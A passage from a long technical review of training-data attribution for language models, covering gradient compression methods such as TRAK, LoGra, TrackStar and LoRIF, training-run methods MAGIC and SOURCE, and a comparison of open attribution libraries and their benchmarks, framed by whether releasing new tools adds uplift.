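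Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence before acting. If they can't, each can estimate the value of acting by assuming that she is the most optimistic person in the group, much as a sensible bidder allows for the tendency of auction winners to overestimate the prize. In their example, where true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when one other person is in the same position, or 1 when three others are.

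If several laboratories privately have the same speed-up for an attribution method, the one most convinced that a release would add nothing is the one that releases it. That laboratory ignores the evidence that the others have stayed silent, possibly for good reasons. The premise that others would soon publish is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since it may be true only because one of them is likely to misjudge what a release would add.

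But the formula assumes independent errors. Researchers who read the same papers and talk at the same conferences probably make similar mistakes, so ten laboratories may amount to three or four independent judgements. A more basic objection is that much of what people have done without general approval turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

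Existing public work further limits the curse for influence functions. The curse is strongest for irreversible steps, though a milder form applies to reversible ones. Making EK-FAC attribution generally available was irreversible, but it has already happened, and a group that now ports the method to another framework cannot release it again. The curse still applies in full to a result that several laboratories hold and none has published, such as a method that needs little compute to run attribution over an entire pretraining corpus.

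## How compressed gradients made attribution reusable

EK-FAC made the curvature practical to compute, but each new batch of queries still requires the gradients of all the training examples. These gradients are too large to store, so an EK-FAC user has to recompute them for every batch. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a single example takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number.

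In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found that EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of query and training sequence per second for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, 256 queries against a billion tokens of text would take 11,300 GPU-hours, or about $45,000 at their quoted rental price of $4 an hour. They ran only four queries per pass, whereas Grosse and colleagues had fitted hundreds into memory, so a careful user would probably pay much less, but would have to pay again for every batch of queries.

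The alternative is to compress the training gradients enough to store them on disk. Researchers can reuse this gradient store for any number of later queries, because each query becomes a search for similar vectors. Several compression methods have appeared since 2023, and each loses some accuracy.

### Random projection

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shrinks gradients by random projection. It multiplies a gradient with $p$ entries by a matrix $P$ of random numbers with only $k$ rows, leaving $k$ numbers. Influence scores are built from dot products, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection very probably keeps dot products roughly intact.

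TRAK treats the network as a linear model around its final parameters and then applies a known formula for logistic regression. Let $f(z)$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer on example $z$, and let $\phi(z) = P\,\nabla f(z)$ be the projected gradient. The score of training example $z_m$ for query $z_q$ is

$$\tau(z_q, z_m) = \phi(z_q)^\top \,(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \phi(z_m)\,(1 - p_m),$$

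where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples and $p_m$ is the probability of the correct answer on $z_m$. This has the same form as the influence function, but the curvature matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is only $k$ by $k$, so a computer can invert it directly. The last factor gives little weight to examples that the model already gets right.

Two models with the same training data and different random seeds can behave differently, and no training example explains the difference. Park and colleagues therefore average the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and then set the smallest scores to zero. They tested TRAK on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and the 1,000-class ImageNet and on the language model BERT-base, and used it to trace facts in mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. They mainly compared it with datamodels,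 a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fits the scores to the outcomes. TRAK reached a similar LDS using, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute.

Projection can also make relevant training examples harder to distinguish from unrelated ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the case where the query is itself a training example, so its own score should stand out. Under the paper's assumptions, projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ multiplies that score by a factor of order $k/d$, while the bound on unrelated examples' scores shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k/d$ is 1/10,000, the query's own score may shrink by a factor of about 10,000, while the bound shrinks by a factor of only about 100.

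A larger $k$ helps, but the projection matrix grows with it. Choe and colleagues calculate that for an 8-billion-parameter model and a $k$ of about 4,000, the matrix alone would take 128 TB. When they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. Few people can train several copies of a large language model either, although Park and colleagues note that checkpoints from a single run can replace them.

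### A shortcut for fine-tuning

People who only want to trace what a model learned in fine-tuning can often skip projection, because many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them. For a layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so its gradients are already small. The curvature still has to be inverted, and *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that does this without an iterative solver.

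The damped curvature of a layer is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the $n$ training gradients $g_i$, plus $\lambda I$. Inverting the average is hard, but inverting the term for one example is easy, because it is the outer product of a single vector plus a multiple of the identity. DataInf inverts first and averages afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

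DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average, which changes the answer. For a layer with one parameter, two training examples with gradients 0 and 2, and $\lambda = 1$, the average squared gradient is 2, so the correct inverse is $1/(2+1)$, or about 0.33. DataInf averages $1/(0+1)$ and $1/(4+1)$ and gets 0.6. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why they recommend the method for LoRA.

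The DataInf paper tests the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to compute exact scores for. On one dataset, DataInf produced 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and more than three hours for the exact calculation. With rank-1 adapters on a paraphrase dataset, its scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.64, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the adapter's rank rose to 4, as expected from the bound.

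The largest language model in the DataInf paper was Llama-2-13B-chat, fine-tuned on three datasets, each with 900 examples in ten classes. On mathematical word problems, 99.9 per cent of DataInf's top-ranked examples belonged to the same class as the query, compared with 26 per cent for the dot product. This is a lenient test, since an example can resemble the query without having changed the model's answer. DataInf's scores for a LoRA-tuned model also cover only the adapter, so they cannot account for anything the model learned in pretraining.

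### Projecting inside each layer

For pretraining data, the full-size gradients remain, and so does the problem of the 128 TB projection matrix. LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues propose, gets around it with the same factorisation of a layer's gradient that K-FAC uses. At each token $t$, it projects the activations $a_t$ and the output gradients $s_t$ separately and multiplies the results:

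$$(P_{\text{in}} \otimes P_{\text{out}}) \sum_t a_t \otimes s_t = \sum_t (P_{\text{in}}\, a_t) \otimes (P_{\text{out}}\, s_t).$$

LoGra never has to build the full gradient. To shrink the gradient of a 4096 by 4096 layer to 32 by 32, ordinary projection needs a random matrix with 17 billion entries, while LoGra needs two with 131,072 entries each. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 GB. The method only works on layers whose gradients split into two factors. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that full projection also handles other kinds of layer, but the gradients of the linear layers that hold most of a language model's weights all split this way.

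Compressing the gradients also shrinks each layer's curvature matrix, so LoGra can compute it directly, without EK-FAC's independence assumption. This may be why it loses so little accuracy. Choe and colleagues tested the methods on two image datasets and on GPT-2 with WikiText by retraining up to 1,800 models. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and well above the other methods.

They then applied LoGra to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of web text as the candidate training data. The stored gradients for the Llama model took 3.5 TB, which costs about ten cents an hour to keep at their prices. Computing them takes about 59 hours on one A100 at the speed they report. After that, the GPU scores 79,000 pairs per second, roughly 6,500 times EK-FAC's rate, so the 256 queries take less than two hours instead of 11,300.

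The retrieved texts often shared a subject or a style with the model's output, though many of those for Pythia-1.4B looked irrelevant. The billion-token sample was less than a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3's 15-trillion-token pretraining data, so it may not have contained the best matches. Choe and colleagues also had to assume that Llama 3's developers had trained on most of the sampled text. Disk space limited them more than compute did, and they estimate that they could have handled over 100 billion tokens with a petabyte.

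LoGra soon supplied the next step after the 2023 EK-FAC study, but it was partly the work of the same people, since Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse worked on both.

### A store for a whole pretraining corpus

Five months after LoGra, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a web corpus with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they stored a projected gradient for every passage in this pretraining corpus, with no filtering or sampling.

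Their method, TrackStar, uses the same two-sided projection as LoGra but adds several corrections:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z_q, z_m) = \frac{G(z_q)\cdot G(z_m)}{\lVert G(z_q)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_m)\rVert}.$$

$V$ is the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already tracks during training. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the score. This has to happen before projection, because projection mixes the parameters together. $R$ is the curvature estimate in the projected space. Chang and colleagues blend in curvature from the queries, so that wording common to all the queries counts for less. They also divide by the lengths of the two vectors, because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank near the top for almost any query.

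Nobody can retrain an 8-billion-parameter model hundreds of times to measure an LDS, so Chang and colleagues devised a substitute, the tail-patch test. They start from the finished model, take one further training step on a single retrieved passage with the pretraining settings, and record how much the probability of the target answer changes. If $\theta$ is the final parameters and $\theta_{+j}$ the parameters after a step on the passage ranked $j$, the result for one query is

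$$\text{tail-patch} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid\theta_{+j}) - p(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\Big],$$

and they average it over all the queries. The test measures the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training. That is close to the local response that influence scores approximate, so the test probably favours gradient methods, and it reveals little about how the model would have turned out without the passage.

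Across 5,415 factual queries, TrackStar's passages had a tail-patch score of 2.11 per cent, compared with 0.83 per cent for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten included at least one such passage for 84.5 per cent of the queries, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues found that many of the influential passages only mention a name or make a type of answer more likely, but they classed a few, including this one, as noise.

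Methods that work on small collections can fail on large ones. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 candidate sentences per query, it found the right ones about as well as originally reported. When it had to choose from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, it found almost none, and its tail-patch score was slightly negative. LoGra's combination of corrections did much better on the same sentences, with a tail-patch score of 0.85 per cent against TrackStar's 0.90. By that measure, TrackStar's extra corrections added little to a method that was already public, though they raised the share of queries with a correct sentence in the top ten from 40 to 50 per cent.

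The compressed gradients for C4 held 65,536 numbers per passage and took up 87 TB. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model was still rising at that size, but Chang and colleagues did not have enough memory to go larger.

### Two vectors instead of a matrix

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the stored gradients further. After LoGra's projection, a layer's gradient is a small matrix. A 32 by 32 matrix, for example, has 1,024 numbers. LoRIF approximates the matrix as the product of a column and a row, $uv^\top$, and stores only the two vectors, which have 64 numbers in total. Adding up $c$ such products gives a closer approximation, and storing a $d_2$ by $d_1$ matrix this way takes $c(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1 d_2$.

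Savings of this size make a store for the largest training sets conceivable. Suppose a model has 256 weight matrices and its corpus has 60 billion sequences of 512 tokens, or about 31 trillion tokens. In rank-1 form, each sequence takes 16,384 numbers, so at one byte per number the store takes about a petabyte. The full 32 by 32 matrices would take 16 petabytes. At Choe and colleagues' prices, storing a petabyte costs about $30 an hour, as much as renting seven or eight A100s. This hypothetical estimate is optimistic, because the real stores described here hold more numbers per sequence and use at least two bytes for each.

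The rank-1 form discards much of each projected gradient. Li and colleagues found that it keeps 30 to 39 per cent of the squared norm for GPT2-small and the open model OLMo-3-7B, and 55 to 74 per cent for the larger Apertus-70B. This loss lowers accuracy. In one GPT2-small setting, the LDS fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

LoRIF recovers the lost LDS by projecting less severely. Shrinking each side of a layer by a factor of 4 instead of 16 makes the projected matrix 16 times larger, but its rank-1 form only 4 times larger. On GPT2-small, this change brought the LDS back to 0.21 with 16.6 GiB of storage, while LoGra needed 143.7 GiB for a similar score.

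Larger projections bring back the curvature problem, because the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of projected dimensions. For a single layer of GPT2-small at the milder projection, it would take more than 80 GB. LoRIF therefore computes a truncated singular value decomposition of the training gradients, which keeps only the $r$ directions in which they are largest. With those directions in $V_r$ and their sizes in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_r$, an algebraic identity due to Woodbury gives the inverse:

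$$\big(V_r \Sigma_r^2 V_r^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda} I - \frac{1}{\lambda^2} V_r \Big(\Sigma_r^{-2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} V_r^\top.$$

Along a kept direction of size $\sigma$, this formula divides the gradient by $\sigma^2 + \lambda$, exactly as the full inverse would. Along every other direction, it divides by $\lambda$ alone, as though the loss had no curvature there. The error is small if most of the curvature lies in a few directions, which studies of neural networks often report. On GPT2-small, keeping far fewer directions than there are dimensions gave an LDS close to the full-curvature result.

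Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on GPT2-small with 233,000 training sequences, on OLMo-3-7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and on Apertus-70B with 3.8 million. The query times below are for a batch of 487 queries on GPT2-small and 1,000 on the larger models.

| Model | Method | Gradient storage | Time per query batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | EK-FAC | none (2.1 GiB of curvature data) | 20 hours | LDS 0.394 |
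| | LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| | LoRIF | 511 GiB | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | tail-patch 0.55% |
| | LoRIF, small store | 81 GiB | 36 s | tail-patch 0.50% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 647 GiB | 470 s | tail-patch 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | tail-patch 0.18% |
| | LoRIF, small store | 334 GiB | 223 s | tail-patch 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | tail-patch 0.39% |

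LoRIF needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGra in settings with comparable accuracy. However, its most accurate setting on GPT2-small was slower than LoGra and saved only about a tenth of the space.

For their tail-patch figures, Li and colleagues modified the test by taking one step on all the top-ranked examples together, 8 for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, and tuning the learning rate by hand. The percentages are therefore not comparable between the two models or with those of Chang and colleagues, but they rank the methods within each model. On GPT2-small, where Li and colleagues could measure both, methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, except one that compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

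Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the relevance of each method's top example from 1 to 5. On OLMo, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGra 2.49, and the two tied on more than half of the queries. An average near 3 suggests that many of the top results were only loosely related to the query.

Compressed gradients let people run repeated queries with little compute, but somebody still has to compute every training gradient once. For OLMo this took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU, and for Apertus at least 180 hours on two. The Apertus examples came to at most 1.9 billion tokens, because Li and colleagues cut each one off at 512 tokens. At the same speed, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Li and colleagues describe LoRIF as practical at frontier scale, but their large tests cover only fine-tuning data.

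### What the savings cost in accuracy

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared compressed and uncompressed methods in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data and measured the LDS over 50 queries. TrackStar, which compressed gradients to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix, scored 0.184, and EK-FAC with uncompressed gradients scored 0.257. TrackStar's score was more than a quarter lower, though some of the difference may come from its normalisation.

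Using only the finished model loses much more accuracy. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983 in the same test, while SOURCE, which approximates the run from a few checkpoints, scored 0.387. But MAGIC needs saved states from training and works backwards through the whole run for each query, so it leaves no gradient store to reuse for the next. Better compression can bring a store's results closer to EK-FAC's, but those are still far from the effects measured by retraining. At this accuracy, a store is better suited to suggesting documents for a person to check than to proving which document caused a reply.

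Compression is also unnecessary for people who know all their queries in advance. They can stream the training data past the model once, score each full gradient against the queries and keep only the scores. Quirke and colleagues provide this option alongside the gradient store. It often works for a developer who selects data to improve a fixed set of benchmarks, but not for a safety team that investigates strange replies as users report them, because every report is a new query. Reusable stores therefore probably help the safety team more, unless the developer keeps changing the benchmarks.

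## What the open libraries already do, and what each new one added

The first premise of the no-uplift argument is that public code already does what a new release would do. Kronfluence, LogIX, dattri, Bergson and dattri-LLM are libraries that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, and they overlap a good deal. Whether a newer library adds anything depends on how well the older ones can do the same job.

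### When one tool can replace another

Two tools are substitutes for a user if she can answer the same question with either, get similar accuracy from both, and run both with the resources she has. EK-FAC, other influence methods and keyword search all produce a ranked list of documents, but each list answers a different question. EK-FAC estimates how a finished model would respond if an example were given slightly more weight. Other methods estimate how the training run would have gone without that example, and keyword search finds documents that share words with the query. The rankings can therefore differ a great deal.

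Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of their library, dattri-LLM, with that of Bergson by running uncompressed EK-FAC in both and correlating the scores with the measured effects of removing training text. On GPT-2, the correlations were 0.66 for dattri-LLM and 0.68 for Bergson. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, both were 0.43, so a user who wants EK-FAC at that size can pick either library.

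The third condition covers access to checkpoints as well as computing time. Some methods need checkpoints from the middle of training, but the developers of Llama and Qwen published only final weights. Quirke and colleagues, who wrote Bergson, point out that users of such models can apply these methods only to their own fine-tuning runs.

### The five libraries

Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores for linear and convolutional layers. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives Llama-3-8B as an example of a model it can handle and recommends LogIX for larger models or many queries. LogIX is the code for LoGra, the layer-by-layer projection method of Choe and colleagues.

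Deng, Li and colleagues built *dattri* (2024) so that researchers could compare attribution methods fairly. It puts many methods behind one interface and adds a benchmark suite with pre-trained models and known answers. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, stores gradients for large models and includes methods that follow the training run. Several of dattri's developers later wrote dattri-LLM for models that need more than one GPU.

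The model sizes below come from two sets of tests. Quirke and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs, and Liu and colleagues used four H200s.

| Library | Main methods | Largest model completed | Use of several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | Gradient dot product, K-FAC, EK-FAC | 32B (dot product), 14B (EK-FAC) | Can split one model across GPUs |
| LogIX | Dot product, K-FAC and EK-FAC on compressed gradients | 32B | One full copy of the model per GPU |
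| dattri | Iterative solvers, EK-FAC, DataInf, TRAK, LoGra, Shapley values | 1.5B (dot product), 0.77B (EK-FAC) | None |
| Bergson | Dot product, TRAK, TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE, MAGIC | 110B (dot product), 14B (EK-FAC) | Can split one model across GPUs |
| dattri-LLM | Dot product, K-FAC, EK-FAC, AdamW-influence | 110B (all but AdamW-influence) | Can split one model across GPUs |

Some of these entries are disputed. The Kronfluence page lists LogIX as compatible with FSDP, the PyTorch tool for splitting a model across GPUs, but Liu and colleagues report that it is not. They ran it with a full copy of the model on each GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 145 GB, slightly more than the 141 GB of memory on an H200, so they could run LogIX only on models up to 32B.

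Using Kronfluence, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC on a 14B model, but Liu and colleagues completed it only on a 3B model. Part of the gap may be because Quirke and colleagues split their model with a different tool, after Kronfluence's own function failed when some parameters were frozen. They also had to patch dattri's EK-FAC before it would run on a transformer. Less experienced users might not manage such repairs.

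Licences are unlikely to stop anyone from using these libraries. Kronfluence has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Kronfluence* (2024), an entry in a directory of open-source projects, and dattri and Bergson have MIT licences. Both licences allow commercial use. The libraries differ more in upkeep. Quirke and colleagues added EK-FAC, per-token gradients and MAGIC to Bergson in the first three months of 2026, and released version 2.4.0 on 21 October. The code for TRAIS-Lab's *dattri* was still changing in late November 2025.

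It isn't clear whether dattri-LLM is available yet. The abstract of the September 2026 paper includes a GitHub address for the source code, but according to the reproducibility statement, the official release will come "upon acceptance of the paper". Until then, it makes sense to treat dattri-LLM as announced software and exclude it from the public baseline. Another group that released equivalent code today would then have some impact, though perhaps only by making it available a few months earlier.

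### How MAGIC and SOURCE follow a training run

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, differentiates through the whole training run. Give every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, step $t$ updates the parameters using the examples in batch $B_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \,\nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

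The final parameters $\theta_T$, and therefore the loss on the query, depend on every weight. MAGIC calculates this dependence backwards:

1. Train the model and save enough of its intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the query loss at the end of training, $v_T = \nabla L(z_q, \theta_T)$.
3. Carry it back through each step with $v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,v_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the curvature of the batch's loss. The vector $v_t$ gives the change in the final query loss if the parameters had been slightly different at step $t$.
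4. At each step, add $-\eta\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)^\top v_{t+1}$ to the score of every example in the batch.

The total for an example is the derivative of the query loss with respect to that example's weight, so a negative total means the example helped. The software never builds $H_t$, because automatic differentiation can compute its product with a vector directly. Real runs use optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, and MAGIC differentiates through those averages too.

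A one-parameter model shows what this adds. Let $\eta = 0.1$ and let the curvature be 5 at every step, so that each step back multiplies $v$ by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The last three steps each use one example with a gradient of 2, and the query gradient at the end is 1. The first of these examples scores −0.05, the second −0.1 and the third −0.2, because later steps partly undo the effect of earlier ones. An influence function computed from the finished model would score all three equally if their gradients in that model were equal.

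The backward pass needs the state of the model at every step, in reverse order. The original version of MAGIC saves a number of states that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $N$, but it recomputes steps repeatedly, so total compute is of order $N \log N$. Quirke and colleagues added a version with compute of order $N$ that stores about $\sqrt{N}$ states, or roughly 100 for 10,000 steps. With four-byte numbers, the weights and two Adam averages of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 84 GB, so 100 states would fill 8.4 TB. Quirke and colleagues also warn that differentiating through training works poorly where small changes in the data have erratic effects, as they do early in pretraining.

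SOURCE is a cheaper approximation. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, designed it because influence functions ignore the optimizer's own tendencies and cannot represent training in several stages. SOURCE cuts the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. The long product of steps then collapses into a formula. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies an example's gradient by

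$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (1-\eta\sigma)^k = \frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma},$$

where an influence function would multiply it by $1/\sigma$. Take $\eta = 0.01$ and $K = 100$. At a curvature of 10, both factors are 0.1. At a curvature of 0.01, the influence function multiplies by 100 and SOURCE by only 0.995, because 100 small steps cannot move the parameter far along a nearly flat direction. The length of training therefore does the work that damping does in EK-FAC.

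The user fits a curvature approximation such as EK-FAC at a checkpoint for each segment. SOURCE then works backward from the last segment. For each one, it scores the examples with the formula above, then multiplies the query gradient by $(1-\eta\sigma)^K$ in each direction to carry it back to the previous segment. *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, a set of files on Hugging Face, lets outsiders try this without training anything. It includes a checkpoint after every 291 steps of a 1,746-step run. SOURCE needs only those checkpoints, while MAGIC has to work back through all 1,746 steps.

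### How much accuracy the newer methods add

The June 2026 scores below come from the test in which Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 four hundred times. By October they had published a longer leaderboard for GPT-2 fine-tuned for four passes over WikiText. It adds a second measure, for which they remove the 1 per cent of the data that a method ranks highest, retrain, and record how much more the query loss rises than after random removal.

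| Method | LDS, June | LDS, October | Extra loss after removal, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | – | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.045 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | – | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| TRAK, eight models | – | 0.138 | 0.032 |

The two LDS columns may not be directly comparable, because the training settings could differ and the October version of TrackStar leaves out its optimizer correction. Even so, SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC shrank from 0.13 to 0.02, and the October confidence intervals overlap. Quirke and colleagues also warn that poorly chosen damping can lower the LDS on very small models. A new method may therefore seem to improve accuracy when tuning an old one could have produced much of the gain.

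MAGIC's lead is too large for that explanation. But Bergson can remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the data order and batches unchanged. Retraining tests that do this suit MAGIC especially well, because MAGIC differentiates that exact run. Anyone who wants to predict a document's effect in a typical run, with a different random order, should expect MAGIC to do less well.

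ASTRA, which refines EK-FAC's estimate with an iterative solver, came second at 0.685. It doesn't need to differentiate through training, so it is probably the more useful addition for users who have only a finished model.

BM25 did surprisingly well on the removal test. Removing its top 1 per cent raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.070 for EK-FAC and 0.045 for TrackStar. BM25 is an old search formula that takes little compute, and it may be a substitute for a gradient library when the goal is to find text whose removal weakens a model on a given topic. The result may not carry over to queries about reasoning or tone, because WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, where text on the same topic shares many names and terms.

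Liu and colleagues used a different test. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for 16 more steps on 512 short blocks of WikiText. Then they replayed the run 50 times, leaving out one block each time, and correlated the measured changes in loss on 64 validation blocks with each method's predictions. Each method ran on one B200 GPU.

On GPT-2, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.833 and took 21 minutes for the 64 queries. AdamW-influence, a method in dattri-LLM that also works backwards through the optimizer's steps, reached 0.845 in 19 minutes. Neither fit in memory on the larger models, but a reduced form of AdamW-influence did. It averages the scores from ten random subsets, each with 8,192 gradient entries per layer. On OLMo-3-7B, this reduced form reached 0.633 in under three minutes. TrackStar reached 0.374, and uncompressed EK-FAC reached 0.402 in 57 minutes.

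This is the best evidence that dattri-LLM offers something the older libraries do not. A user who fine-tunes a 7B model could get much better attributions from dattri-LLM, on one GPU, than from any method that completed the test in Bergson. But a run of 16 steps is far shorter than ordinary fine-tuning, and errors may build up over thousands of steps. The method also needs the optimizer's state from during training, so a user can't apply it to a model that somebody else has already trained.

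### How much faster the newest library is

Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. They ran Qwen models from 0.5B to 110B on four H200 GPUs, scoring 512 sequences of 512 tokens against one query, or four queries for the two largest models. Each library used the largest batch that fit in memory. The speeds for EK-FAC are given below in sequences per second, and a dash means the library ran out of memory.

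| Library | 0.5B | 3B | 14B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM, compressed | 337 | 116 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX, compressed | 49.9 | 25.6 | 12.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Kronfluence, uncompressed | 8.3 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Bergson, uncompressed | 2.9 | 1.0 | – | – | – |

The largest speedups come from comparing different calculations. Kronfluence and Bergson fitted EK-FAC to the full gradients, while dattri-LLM first shrank each layer's gradient to 64 by 64. LogIX did the same, so it is the fairer comparison, and dattri-LLM's speed advantage over it falls from 6.8 times at 0.5B parameters to 2.3 times at 32B. Bergson also completed plain gradient dot products at 110B, where dattri-LLM was 1.4 times as fast. The average speedup therefore overstates the gain for people who work on large models.

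A smaller test controlled more variables, running all three libraries on Pythia-410M with one A40 GPU and the same batch size. Uncompressed EK-FAC for a single query took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence. With 16 queries, the times were 230, 461 and 360 seconds, and Kronfluence used the least memory. dattri-LLM was thus about 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the others, which is useful but would make an otherwise infeasible job feasible for few users.

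Part of the speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. One can build a layer's full gradient matrix $G$, or keep the activation vectors $a_t$ and output gradients $s_t$ behind it and compare examples $i$ and $j$ through the identity

$$\langle G^{(i)}, G^{(j)}\rangle = \sum_{t}\sum_{u} \langle a^{(i)}_t, a^{(j)}_u\rangle\,\langle s^{(i)}_t, s^{(j)}_u\rangle.$$

Both routes give the same answer but require different amounts of computation. For a layer with 4096 inputs and outputs and sequences of 512 tokens, comparing one pair of examples takes about 2 billion operations through the vectors and 17 billion through the matrices. But comparing 32 examples with 32 others takes 2.2 trillion through the vectors and only 0.57 trillion through the matrices, because each matrix is reused in 32 comparisons. The library estimates the computation each route requires for every layer and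 picks the one that requires less. When Liu and colleagues forced it to use a single route throughout, the wrong choice made runs 16 to 50 per cent slower, so choosing the route for each layer accounts for only part of the reported advantage.

### What running at 110 billion parameters required

In these tests, only dattri-LLM completed K-FAC and EK-FAC on the 72B and 110B models. The other libraries needed too much memory. The 110B model has 80 blocks, each with three large matrices that are 49,152 wide on one side. Uncompressed EK-FAC needs a square matrix of that width for each of them. At four bytes per entry, these square matrices take up 2.3 TB in total, roughly four times the memory of four H200s.

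Compression removes this problem, and LogIX already supported compression. In the test, LogIX lacked a way to split the model across GPUs, which Bergson and Kronfluence had. The newest library combines compression and model splitting, which were already public in separate programs, and a competent engineer could probably have added splitting to LogIX. A frontier laboratory could also have used more GPUs. Grosse and colleagues had already fitted EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion parameters in 2023.

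It is also uncertain whether the scores are good at this size. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only up to 7B, where compressing EK-FAC lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303. TrackStar, which Bergson already offers, scored 0.374 on the same model but did worse than compressed EK-FAC on the two smaller ones. At 5.6 sequences per second, a billion tokens of text would take about four days on the four GPUs. A longer run would probably average a higher speed, because the measured speed includes the time spent fitting the curvature.

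### Tests from outside the library teams

Each of these benchmarks was run by a team that built a competing library, and the team's choices affect the results. Quirke and colleagues compared Bergson with Kronfluence and dattri but left out LogIX, the fastest rival on curvature methods in the later test. Liu and colleagues tested LogIX, but their feature table has a tick for dattri-LLM in every row. The two teams also disagree about whether Kronfluence can compress gradients. Both may have acted in good faith, since people know how to tune their own software better than anyone else's.

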